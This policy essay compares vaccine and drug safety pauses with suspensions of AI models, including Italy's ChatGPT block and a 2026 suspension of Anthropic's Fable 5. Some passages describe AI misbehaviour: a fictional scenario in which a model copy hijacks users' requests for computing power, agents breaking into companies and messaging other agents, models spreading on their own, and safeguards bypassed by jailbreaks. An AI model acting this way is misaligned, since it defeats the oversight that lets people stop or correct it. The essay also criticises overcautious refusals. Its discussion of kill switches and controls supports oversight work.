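On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended that doctors pause their use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. The agencies had six reports of people with both blood clots in the veins that drain the brain and low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Schuchat and Marks (2021) reported in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* that more than 6.8 million doses had been given by then. That is fewer than one reported case per million doses.

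Six cases were still well above what chance would normally produce. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a study of the whole population of Finland, found a background rate of 0.18 cases per million people per 28 days. At that rate, 6.8 million people would have about 1.2 cases in the four weeks after vaccination, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 700. The Finnish records ran until April 2, 2021, so the American officials almost certainly didn't have this figure when they decided, but they knew the combination was extremely rare.

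The pattern of cases was stronger evidence than their number. All six patients were women between 18 and 48, and their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection. Judging by case rates that the CDC published later, women aged 18 to 49 had received fewer than two million doses. Even if this clot is three times as common among them as in Finland generally, the chance of six or more cases by coincidence would be about 1 in 1,700. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because nobody picked out younger women until after the cases appeared. But doctors in Europe had just described very similar illnesses after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses related technology, and this made coincidence much less plausible.

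#### What the pause was for

The pause was meant to prevent more clots, but Schuchat and Marks explained that it would also help doctors recognise the condition and treat it properly. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. The pause could therefore save people who had already received the vaccine, which ending new vaccinations alone could not do. Suspending an AI model might help in a similar way if it gave hospitals or banks time to fix flaws that the model had already revealed to attackers.

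The pause also brought more cases to light. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 cases by April 21, 12 of them involving clots in the brain's veins. Three of the 15 patients had died. Brain-clot cases had doubled in nine days, while the number of doses had risen by only about 17 percent. The rate was 7 cases per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million in older women, with no reported cases in men since the vaccine's release.

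The CDC's advisory committee then estimated that a million doses given to younger women would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19 in a month, and cause about seven cases of the clotting illness. If one case in five was fatal, as in the first 15, one or two of those seven women would die. For women over 50, a million doses would prevent 394 deaths and cause about one case. On April 23 the committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

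The calculation compared the vaccine with no vaccine, which was a serious gap because younger women in the United States could usually get an mRNA vaccine instead. For many of them, the relevant comparison was between this vaccine and an mRNA one. The FDA moved closer to that view in May 2022. After 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, it limited the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take another.

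The pause still seems justified. It lasted ten days, most Americans had another vaccine available, and doctors learned how to treat a deadly condition. Officials also didn't need a formal order, because vaccination sites followed their recommendation.

#### Did it put people off vaccination?

Critics feared that the pause would frighten people away from every COVID-19 vaccine. It certainly reduced confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. MacNeil and colleagues cite polling in which willingness to take it fell from 49 to 19 percent. The evidence about other vaccines is mixed but mostly reassuring.

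Researchers surveyed 1,143 unvaccinated people before the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause and again a few days into it. Northwestern's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that their intentions to get vaccinated stayed stable and, if anything, rose slightly. Surveying the same people twice is a good design, but the second survey came too early to detect a slow loss of trust.

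Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) used much larger internet surveys in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) following vaccination*. Among unvaccinated people, the share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Part of the rise probably came from willing people leaving the group as they got vaccinated. But among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling before the pause and rose during it, which suggests that the pause did some harm that doesn't show in the overall average.

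The most pessimistic estimate comes from a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), which calculated that the pause left 11 million fewer Americans vaccinated by mid-June and may have led to 500 additional deaths from COVID-19. If that is right, the pause caused far more deaths than it prevented. Kohler used actual vaccinations, which are better evidence than stated intentions. But the result depends on a model of how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause, and the COVID-19 Consortium's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* attributes the slowdown to a shortage of people who still wanted the vaccine. The true effect was probably much smaller than 11 million, though the surveys don't prove that it was zero.

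In *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* (PLOS Blogs), Hilda Bastian reviewed 12 studies of the American and European pauses and found little sign that worries had spread to other vaccines. South Africa fared worse when it also paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, because vaccination stopped for two weeks just before a large wave of infections. The same six American cases were a weaker reason to pause there, since South Africa had no other vaccine to offer.

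### Vioxx: action that came late

The American drug company Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. It was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In Merck's VIGOR trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems compared with naproxen, an older drug. But 20 people taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. The November 2000 article reporting the trial included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx users, because the other three occurred after a cut-off date.

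Merck argued that naproxen had protected people's hearts, as aspirin does. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. But naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks to account for the whole difference, far more than aspirin does in most trials. A combination of some protection from naproxen, some harm from Vioxx and some chance was more plausible, since the comparison was based on only 24 heart attacks. In April 2002 the FDA added the heart findings to Vioxx's label, and the drug stayed on sale.

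A second trial, APPROVe, settled the main question. It tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel, this time comparing the drug with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 of the 1,287 people taking Vioxx and 26 of the 1,299 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004, before any regulator ordered it to. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

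#### When was the evidence sufficient?

Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2004 that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. They pooled the available trials and found that, by the end of 2000, people taking Vioxx had suffered about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as people in the comparison groups. Merck objected that this result depended mostly on VIGOR, so the same doubt about naproxen applied. Merck could also cite a pooled analysis from 2001 that found no excess risk with Vioxx compared with a placebo or painkillers other than naproxen.

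Joseph Ross and colleagues, several of whom had advised people suing Merck, later avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only trials that used a placebo. They found a 35 percent higher risk of heart and circulatory events or death by June 2001, which was borderline statistically significant, and a 39 percent higher risk by April 2002, when the evidence was somewhat firmer. Because they checked the data retrospectively at several dates, the first result to cross the usual 5 percent threshold was weaker evidence than it appears.

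On these figures, the FDA had good reason by early 2001 to demand a prominent warning and a trial designed to measure heart risk. By the spring of 2002, there was a reasonable case for suspending the drug. Vioxx relieved pain but did not save lives, and most patients could take something else, so regulators did not need near certainty to act. If it had been a cancer drug with no substitute, waiting for the results of the APPROVe trial might have been right.

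Spontaneous reports were unlikely to show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers. At the rates in APPROVe, a doctor with 50 such patients would expect 0.4 serious events a year without Vioxx and 0.75 with it, a difference too small for any doctor to notice. The clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine were so unusual that six cases stood out within weeks, but Vioxx could cause tens of thousands of heart attacks without any single case looking unusual.

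AI may cause both obvious and hidden harm. An agent that breaks into a company and leaves messages for other agents is easy to recognise. A model that makes fraudulent emails slightly more convincing might do more damage in total, but each victim would see an ordinary scam. Officials who wait for striking reports will tend to miss hidden harm, and they will need controlled comparisons to find it.

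### What AI oversight lacks

Drug regulators can combine a shared collection of reports with an estimate of how many people took the drug and a background rate. New laws have begun to provide a shared collection of reports for AI, but only for a narrow range of events.

In the EU, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for an initial report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office also accepts reports from the public. New York's RAISE Act sets a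 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027. The proposed FRONTIER Act would override such state requirements.

These duties alert officials to important events, but they would not reveal a pattern like the one in the vaccine reports. They mostly cover severe events that have already happened, and a company must recognise an event as reportable before it sends anything. Companies can easily fail to do this, as OpenAI did when it failed to file a required report in Europe. A drug safety database also accepts thousands of minor and doubtful reports, which can reveal a problem when combined even though each is useless alone. The nearest equivalent for AI, the OECD's monitor, relies on news coverage, so it will overrepresent whatever journalists find interesting.

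None of these duties requires a regular count of exposure, but the European Commission could request one under its power to demand information. The most useful count would separate types of use, such as the number of medical conversations or of tasks in which an agent could run code. A company can produce figures like this, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations.

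That figure is hard to interpret without a background rate, which reporting duties alone cannot provide. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. A chatbot with ten million users should therefore have about 220 who become ill in any month, even if it has no effect on anyone's mind. The number alone would not make forty alarming reports in a month evidence of harm. The reports would be much better evidence if the patients' delusions repeated things the chatbot had told them, or if the illness was more common among new users of one version than among similar people using the previous one.

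For crimes that people commit with AI, officials rarely have even a rough background rate, because many victims of fraud or hacking never report it and nobody can tell how many of the attackers used a model. Providers could partly make up for the missing rate by releasing a new version to a random share of users first and comparing misuse between those users and the rest. They would have to do this before an emergency, and the comparison would still miss anyone who had moved to another company's model.

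## What a mistaken suspension costs

Early evidence about AI harm is often limited, so officials will sometimes suspend a model that was not dangerous enough to justify it. The harm from a mistaken suspension is easy to overlook because it affects many people slightly, but officials can estimate it, and researchers have measured parts of it in a few cases.

### The parts of the cost

| Part | What to estimate | Why it is hard to see |
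|---|---|---|
| Lost use | Extra time or worse results with the next-best tool | Each user loses only a little |
| Interrupted systems | Products that stop working, and the labour of moving them to another model | The provider may not know what its customers have built |
| Lost protective uses | Software flaws, frauds or illnesses that people find late or never | Nobody traces a later attack back to the suspension |
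| Less safe substitutes | Users who get round the block or choose a model with weaker safeguards | They have reason to hide it |
| Weaker trust | People who ignore the next warning | It appears only in the next emergency |

Lost use is the simplest part to calculate. Suppose 200,000 programmers lose a model for ten working days, and each needs 20 more minutes a day to do the same work with a replacement. At $60 an hour, the lost time is worth $20 a day per programmer, or $40 million in all. The estimate must account for the replacement, because if the model saved two hours a day compared with using no AI, ignoring replacements would raise the figure to $240 million.

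The provider's lost revenue shouldn't be counted in full with the other losses, because customers who switch to a rival only move their spending from one company to another. But a provider that expects to lose customers over every reported flaw has less reason to look for flaws or report them.

When a model is suspended, software that depends on it can fail without warning. On the evening of June 12, 2026, Willison ran a script that kept sending requests to Fable 5 until access ended. A business whose software called the model by name would have started getting errors at about the same moment, unless its engineers had already added a fallback to another model.

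The best evidence on trust comes from tornado warnings. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. A provider can switch off a hosted model whether or not the public believes the warning, so the effect may be smaller for AI. It would be larger for an open-weight model, because officials would have to persuade people to stop using their own copies.

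### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, restates the grounds for the order, which went well beyond the fault: OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected, it lacked a legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

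The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to answer, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2023). As with Fable 5, the result was broader than the order, which restricted data processing. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for everyone in Italy.

The president had acted alone, under a rule for urgent cases, and the authority's board ratified the order on April 8. By then OpenAI had met the board by video and asked it to lift the restriction. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30 to get the order suspended:

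- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training;
- let people object to that use, whether or not they had an account;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was impossible;
- show the notice to users before they registered or returned;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- give users an easy way to object to training on their data, if it relied on "legitimate interest" instead;
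- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

OpenAI had later deadlines for the other two requirements. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by May 15 and submit a plan for proper age checks by May 31. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after the block began.

None of the nine conditions concerned the security fault that had prompted the case. Most required notices and forms, which the Garante could have demanded by a deadline while ChatGPT stayed available. The block probably made OpenAI move faster. But OpenAI had already trained the models on the disputed data, and it restored access without retraining them.

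Nobody has settled whether the 2023 suspension was a mistake. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled that decision in March 2026. The court held that the case should have passed to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had an established Irish subsidiary (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken data protection law (PPC Land, 2026), and the 2023 order was not before it. The studies of the block are still useful, because losing a tool harms its users just as much whether or not the officials were right.

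#### Software developers

Researchers have mostly used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the date of each contribution. They compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries that kept ChatGPT.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. But releases are rare, and the study found no significant fall in broader measures of activity.

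Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 users across four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant overall change in output. Less experienced programmers produced more, perhaps because the ChatGPT of early 2023 made errors that beginners failed to notice. But programmers became about a third less likely to close an "issue", a reported bug or request, on a given day.

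*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including all of Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT. Italian output fell by 8.7 percent in the first week of the block and by 6.4 percent over the whole block. It returned to its earlier level once ChatGPT was available again. Programmers also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages during the block, but that result is statistically weak.

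The longer study is probably the better guide to a month's suspension. Its estimate amounts to a little over one lost working day per programmer. That average includes programmers who never used ChatGPT, so if a third of all programmers used it, each user lost about four days. The loss from a suspension today may be larger, because programmers in 2023 still had GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, and had not yet handed whole tasks to AI agents.

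#### Getting round the block

Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. On the first working day of the block, Google searches in Italy about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky would otherwise have expected. Over the week, the number of people using Tor bridges, hard-to-block entrances to an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent.

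Searches don't show how many people got around the block. Anyone who did was using the same chatbot as before, without the new privacy notices or an age check, so the block achieved nothing for them. An official estimating the benefit of suspending a model in one country should exclude these users.

#### Share prices

The largest estimate comes from the stock market. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the block, shares of Italian companies in the industries most exposed to ChatGPT, such as information and professional services, did about 9 percent worse than the comparison predicted. The effect was larger for small and young companies. The exposed companies' shares had not rebounded two months after ChatGPT returned. The Italian market as a whole did not fall significantly.

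A nine percent fall is far more than the lost work was worth. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit earns about 0.6 percent of its value in a month, so even losing a full month's profit would not justify such a fall. Investors may have feared years of stricter regulation, which would also explain why the shares didn't recover. Or something else may have hurt a few large companies that spring, which could have moved the result because the study gives large firms more weight.

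*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later article by the same researchers, focuses on financial analysts. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. This evidence is more convincing because both groups were studying the same firms and only one had lost ChatGPT.

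### The AstraZeneca pauses of March 2021

A suspension can also lead to deaths. On March 11, 2021, Denmark paused AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of unusual blood clots. Germany, France and Italy paused it on March 15 and resumed on March 19, the day after the European Medicines Agency announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

The pauses were only partly mistaken. Among people under 50, the agency counted 12 cases of blood clots in the brain's veins when it would have expected 1.35, and several countries soon reserved the vaccine for older people. But for a 75-year-old, the risk was much too small to justify delaying vaccination during a wave of infections.

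In 2021, Davide Faranda and colleagues estimated how many deaths interrupting vaccination would cause in France and Italy. They used an epidemic model that moves people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. Vaccination takes people out of the susceptible group, so an interruption leaves more of them to catch the virus and pass it on. The researchers concluded that deaths from the interruption would far exceed deaths from clots, even if the side effects were as common and severe as anyone then feared. They called their figures "Fermi estimates", or rough calculations of scale.

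By a simpler calculation, the number of deaths caused by a pause depends heavily on whether clinics catch up. About 400 people a day were then dying of COVID-19 in Italy, or 4.7 a week per 100,000 inhabitants. Suppose a four-day pause cancels 250,000 injections while 20 million people are waiting, and the vaccine prevents 80 percent of deaths. If clinics work extra hours and those 250,000 people wait only one more week, about 9 of them die because of the delay. If clinics never catch up, all 20 million wait four days longer, and about 430 die. Neither figure includes deaths from infections that vaccination would have stopped people from passing on, and the second holds only if the epidemic doesn't ease.

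The pauses may also have damaged confidence in the vaccine. YouGov found that between February and March, the share of people who considered it unsafe rose by 27 percentage points in Italy, to 43 percent, and by 18 points in France, to 61 percent. Reports of fatal clots would have frightened people even without a pause, so the pauses account for only part of the increase. Bastian's review found that the worry was mostly limited to that one vaccine.

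The same pause can do much less harm in one country than in another. Norway, for example, had few infections and could offer other vaccines. In April, its public health institute advised dropping AstraZeneca's vaccine altogether because younger Norwegians were more likely to die from it than from COVID-19.

### What the June 2026 suspension cost

No one has published a measured estimate of the losses from suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and for longer to customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig also advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

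Most customers, probably including Legion LegalTech, lost little because they had barely begun to use Fable and still had Anthropic's older models.

#### The security professionals' letter

The strongest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised their open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. AI Village, a group that has run public contests to break AI safeguards, helped draft it. Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) counted just over 30 signatories on June 15. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put it at nearly 150 the next day.

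AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) explains the harm the drafters had in mind. Attackers are taking less and less time to exploit a software flaw after someone reports it, and many independent developers keep up only with the help of AI coding agents. Many of those developers are not American, although American companies and agencies run their code. Stamos told Axios that the government had also set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research, which could discourage companies from building such tools.

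One of the letter's arguments weakens another. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi could all reproduce what Fable had done in the Amazon tests. If so, Fable gave attackers little, but defenders who lost it could also switch to those models and lose little. The signatories could reply that defenders do thousands of routine repairs, so a slightly better tool saves them a lot of work overall. That is plausible, but then defenders would lose time and money, a much smaller loss than the letter's warnings about national security suggest.

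The argument is much stronger for Mythos 5, which had no public equivalent. Its users were vetted partners looking for flaws in important software. Some went two weeks without it before the government let them back in on June 26, and the others waited 19 days. Amazon's finding gave little reason to cut them off, since it concerned bypassing safeguards that Mythos mostly didn't have. The reported suspicion about Chinese access was the only known evidence that concerned Mythos directly.

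#### The cost after the model came back

Anthropic's repair made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests, and those refusals continued after July 1. If each day of extra refusals harmed users one-twentieth as much as a day without the model, the total harm after 380 days would equal that of the 19-day suspension. Companies often replace a model sooner than that, but they may keep the filter for its successor.

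The real figure is unknown. Officials who require a repair before lifting a suspension should ask how many harmless requests the safeguards block before and after the change. Otherwise the provider has a strong incentive to choose a filter that blocks too much, because officials will notice a dangerous answer but not a needless refusal, which only users will see.

### When a short pause is cheap insurance

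Many people would readily accept these harms, reasoning that a few days without a chatbot are minor compared with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and that officials can restore the model as soon as they know it is safe. Sometimes they are right. Suspending a four-day-old model for a weekend does little harm if older versions keep running. If testers use the weekend to compare the model with its rivals, which nobody in government seems to have done before the June order, the pause also gives officials the information they need to make the decision.

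The comparison with insurance fails if the pause prevents no harm and nobody learns anything from it. It also fails when alarms are frequent. If testers reproduce one new jailbreak a month and officials suspend the model for a week each time, users lose it for almost a quarter of the year. A short pause may also grow longer. Denmark announced a two-week pause in AstraZeneca vaccinations in March 2021, extended it, and then abandoned the vaccine.

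#### How the cost grows

The first days of a suspension are often the worst for ordinary users, because they have to find another tool and learn to use it. Each day after that may disrupt them less. Later days are worse for businesses that depend on the model if they can survive a few days on savings or manual work but not a month.

When a suspension interrupts protective uses of a model, the daily harm grows over time because undiscovered flaws accumulate. Suppose defenders find ten fewer flaws a day without the model, and all of those flaws stay open until it returns. A ten-day suspension then produces 550 "flaw-days" (one flaw open for one day), and a 20-day suspension produces 2,100, nearly four times as many.

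A few critical users can also account for more of the loss than everyone else combined. In the example of 200,000 programmers, suppose that 1 percent protect hospitals and power companies, and that losing the model raises the expected damage from attacks by $2,500 a day for each of these programmers. Over ten days that comes to $50 million, more than all the other programmers lose together. An official who can't measure every use should therefore start by finding these critical users.

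Both calculations change if there is a good substitute. If another model finds eight of the ten missing flaws, the exposure falls by 80 percent. But the substitute has to be available in practice. A hospital may need weeks to approve a new supplier, and if officials suspend several models for the same fault, the obvious replacements become unavailable at the same time. South Africa's pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was harmful because there was no readily available substitute.

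### Who pays without being heard

The provider can argue with officials before a suspension and challenge it afterwards, but most of the people harmed by a mistaken one can do neither. A volunteer in Brazil who maintains software used by American banks had no way to tell the Commerce Department what Fable was worth to him, and the banks' customers would not have known they had anything at stake. Small companies are in a similar position. They may depend on a cheap hosted model because they can't afford specialists. Italy's youngest and smallest exposed firms seem to have been hit hardest, if the share-price study is right.

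The law does little to correct this. In an EU court, a developer can't establish urgency by pointing to its customers' losses, and the proposed FRONTIER Act offers the hearing to the developer. A developer will mention its customers when that helps its case, but its interests differ from theirs. For example, it may accept an overcautious filter to get a model back on sale, even though the filter will refuse some of its users' legitimate requests.

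The people a dangerous model would harm take no part in the decision either, and nobody can identify them in advance. Officials are supposed to represent them. Officials could represent users too if they had to list, before suspending a model, who depends on it and what those people would use instead. A provider could supply much of this information within hours from its largest accounts and a sample of its logs, though those records would miss people who use the model through another company's product.

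## Choosing the measure and checking what it can undo

Officials who know which people depend on a model can often spare them by choosing a narrower measure than full suspension. A narrower measure also needs less evidence, because a mistake does less harm. *Deployment Corrections*, an early statement of this idea by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, recommends a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering a model's answers, and a high one for shutting the model down.

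Developers can also combine measures. In one of the framework's examples, a developer has clear evidence that someone is using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the model running for a list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

### The range of measures

The measures below run roughly from mildest to strongest. The speeds are estimates for a hosted model whose provider has prepared in advance.

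| Measure | Speed | What it stops | What it breaks | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters | Minutes for a stricter setting, weeks for a new filter | Requests of a known kind | Similar but harmless requests | Provider |
| Block on one function | Minutes to hours | Misuse that needs the function, such as image editing | Products built on that function | Provider, or a business within its own product |
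| Slower or capped use | Minutes | Misuse on a large scale | Heavy automated use | Provider |
| Verified users only | Hours for customers the provider already knows, weeks for others | Misuse by strangers | Access for anyone unverified | Provider |
| Regional block | Hours | Use by people in the region who don't have a VPN | All legitimate use there | Provider, or a government through internet companies |
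| Requests sent to an older model | Hours, if the older model is still running | Misuse that needs the newer abilities | Work that needs them | Provider, or a customer that has prepared |
| Return to the previous version | About a day | Faults that came with the latest update | The update's improvements | Provider |
| Full suspension | Minutes to hours | All use through the provider | Every product that depends on the model | Provider, if necessary under a government order |
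| Permanent withdrawal | Normally months of notice, but immediate after a suspension | All use through the provider, for good | Every product that depends on the model, for good | Provider |

The order is only approximate. A regional block affects fewer people than a full suspension, but it has the same effect on someone living in the region. Some measures also suit only one kind of danger. A cap on prompts would hinder a gang trying to generate a million fraudulent emails, but it would not stop a poisoner who needs one recipe. Returning to the previous version worked against GPT-4o's flattery because the update had caused it, but would not help with a fault that every version shares.

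Operators of AI agents can act on an even smaller scale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

Officials can't assume that every provider has these options ready. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures for limiting use, suspending a customer, retiring a version and closing the whole platform, and found four companies that offered them, each only in part. OpenAI, for instance, documents how it warns customers by email before it retires a model, which is useful for a planned withdrawal but not for an immediate one.

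### Matching the evidence to the measure

An official needs evidence of danger, and also some evidence that the chosen measure would reduce the danger and that a milder one would not. If testers have traced the fault to one function, their evidence supports little more than blocking that function. If nobody knows the cause, a wider measure is easier to justify.

Two of the fictional scenarios in *Deployment Corrections* show how a narrow measure can be inadequate. In one, about 15 percent of a model's answers suddenly have nothing to do with the users' questions. An automatic rule suspends the model for everyone except essential customers. Security staff then notice that the strange answers all concern biology, cannot explain why, and shut the model off completely. One copy of the model had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. In the other, a company considers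 keeping its model available to approved customers during a wave of attacks. It decides against this because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Evidence that attackers can impersonate approved customers is therefore a good reason to go further than limiting access to those customers.

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to weigh the evidence. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, cost it $440 million in under an hour. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that overseers be able to detect and stop a dangerous action faster than the AI system can carry it out. Stopping a fast agent in time requires an automatic trigger. Such a trigger acts on little evidence, so it is best suited to a measure that staff can reverse within minutes if the alarm is false, such as pausing one agent.

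### Can the suspension be undone?

The provider can usually restore a hosted model quickly, but some damage from the suspension remains. Customers who have moved to a rival may not return, and agents may have stopped halfway through a task. Suppose an agent takes $500 out of one account and loses access to its model before paying the money into another. When the model comes back, the agent may have lost track of its progress and take the $500 again. A provider can avoid much of the damage from interrupted tasks by letting agents finish their current step before cutting them off, but it shouldn't do this for agents that are themselves the suspected danger.

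If the danger was real, restoring the model quickly may be the wrong aim. When a model has caused losses while acting beyond what its safeguards could control, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that the operator check everything the model did during that time and repair the harm. The model could resume only after someone had tested the safeguards against the abilities it had shown.

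Preparation makes a suspension much easier to reverse. *Deployment Corrections* advises developers and their safety-critical customers to agree in advance on a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) gives similar advice to organisations in general. *Deployment Corrections* also recommends exceptions to contracts that guarantee minimum uptime, since a provider facing penalties might restore a dangerous model too early.

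Early chatbots rarely needed such plans. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products depended on either. The framework raised the concern that companies would become less willing to act as more customers built on their models.

The framework's list of forms of shutdown includes decommissioning, in which the developer destroys the model and its associated data. An emergency order should never require this, because it can't be reversed. Investigators would lose the evidence they needed to determine whether the alarm was false, and if it was, nobody could restore the model. The order should instead require the provider to keep the weights and logs.

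### Can the deployment be undone?

Suspending a hosted model stops it from giving new answers, but people keep the answers they already have. *Deployment Corrections* separates containing an incident from fixing its cause. If a user has already circulated a pathogen design, containment has failed, though restricting the model may still prevent the next user from getting one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly accepts that an off switch works well for a model on known machines, but it may not stop a wider process once other people and systems have acted on the model's output.

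Downloaded weights are harder to deal with. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts OpenAI's quick reversal of the GPT-4o update with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone (some of these were probably repeat downloads). Hugging Face could stop downloads from its site by removing the file. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but a determined person can find a reposted copy. The developer can also publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

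Many of the copies have been modified. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have retrained to drop their safeguards. Removing the original leaves these in circulation, often under other names. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes hidden fingerprints that can help investigators trace a modified copy to its source, but these are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. It also suggests watching how people abuse similar hosted models, which may hint at how they are using the downloaded ones.

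A suspension has even less effect on a model that a rival has trained on the suspended model's answers. The rival can't collect more answers, but its model keeps what it has already learned. To suspend that model too, an official would need separate evidence that the dangerous ability had carried over.

Cloud companies offer the best remaining way to limit copies. *Deployment Corrections* notes that most large-scale AI use runs on their machines, so they can help identify who is running a model and cut them off. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives them a similar role when a model is trying to spread on its own. Cloud companies could stop a large criminal operation this way, but not someone running a copy on a home computer.

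Evidence about an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release. Casper and colleagues recommend studying staged releases, in which a developer offers partial access first and watches for unexpected uses. An official could reasonably ask for a short delay on weaker evidence than a suspension would require, because the developer can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out. A delay also postpones the benefits of release. For example, Casper and colleagues point out that the open release of DeepSeek R1 let outside researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

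### When equally capable rivals remain

Even a complete shutdown may achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a comparison that OpenAI made in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge about biological risks, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On that evidence, suspending any one of these models would have put almost no dangerous knowledge out of reach. But this was only one test, and models with similar scores on it may differ on harder tasks.

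Legitimate users can also switch to a rival provider, but often more slowly. A criminal can open an account the same day, while a hospital has to approve the new supplier first, so a suspension could disrupt the hospital for longer than it delays the criminal.

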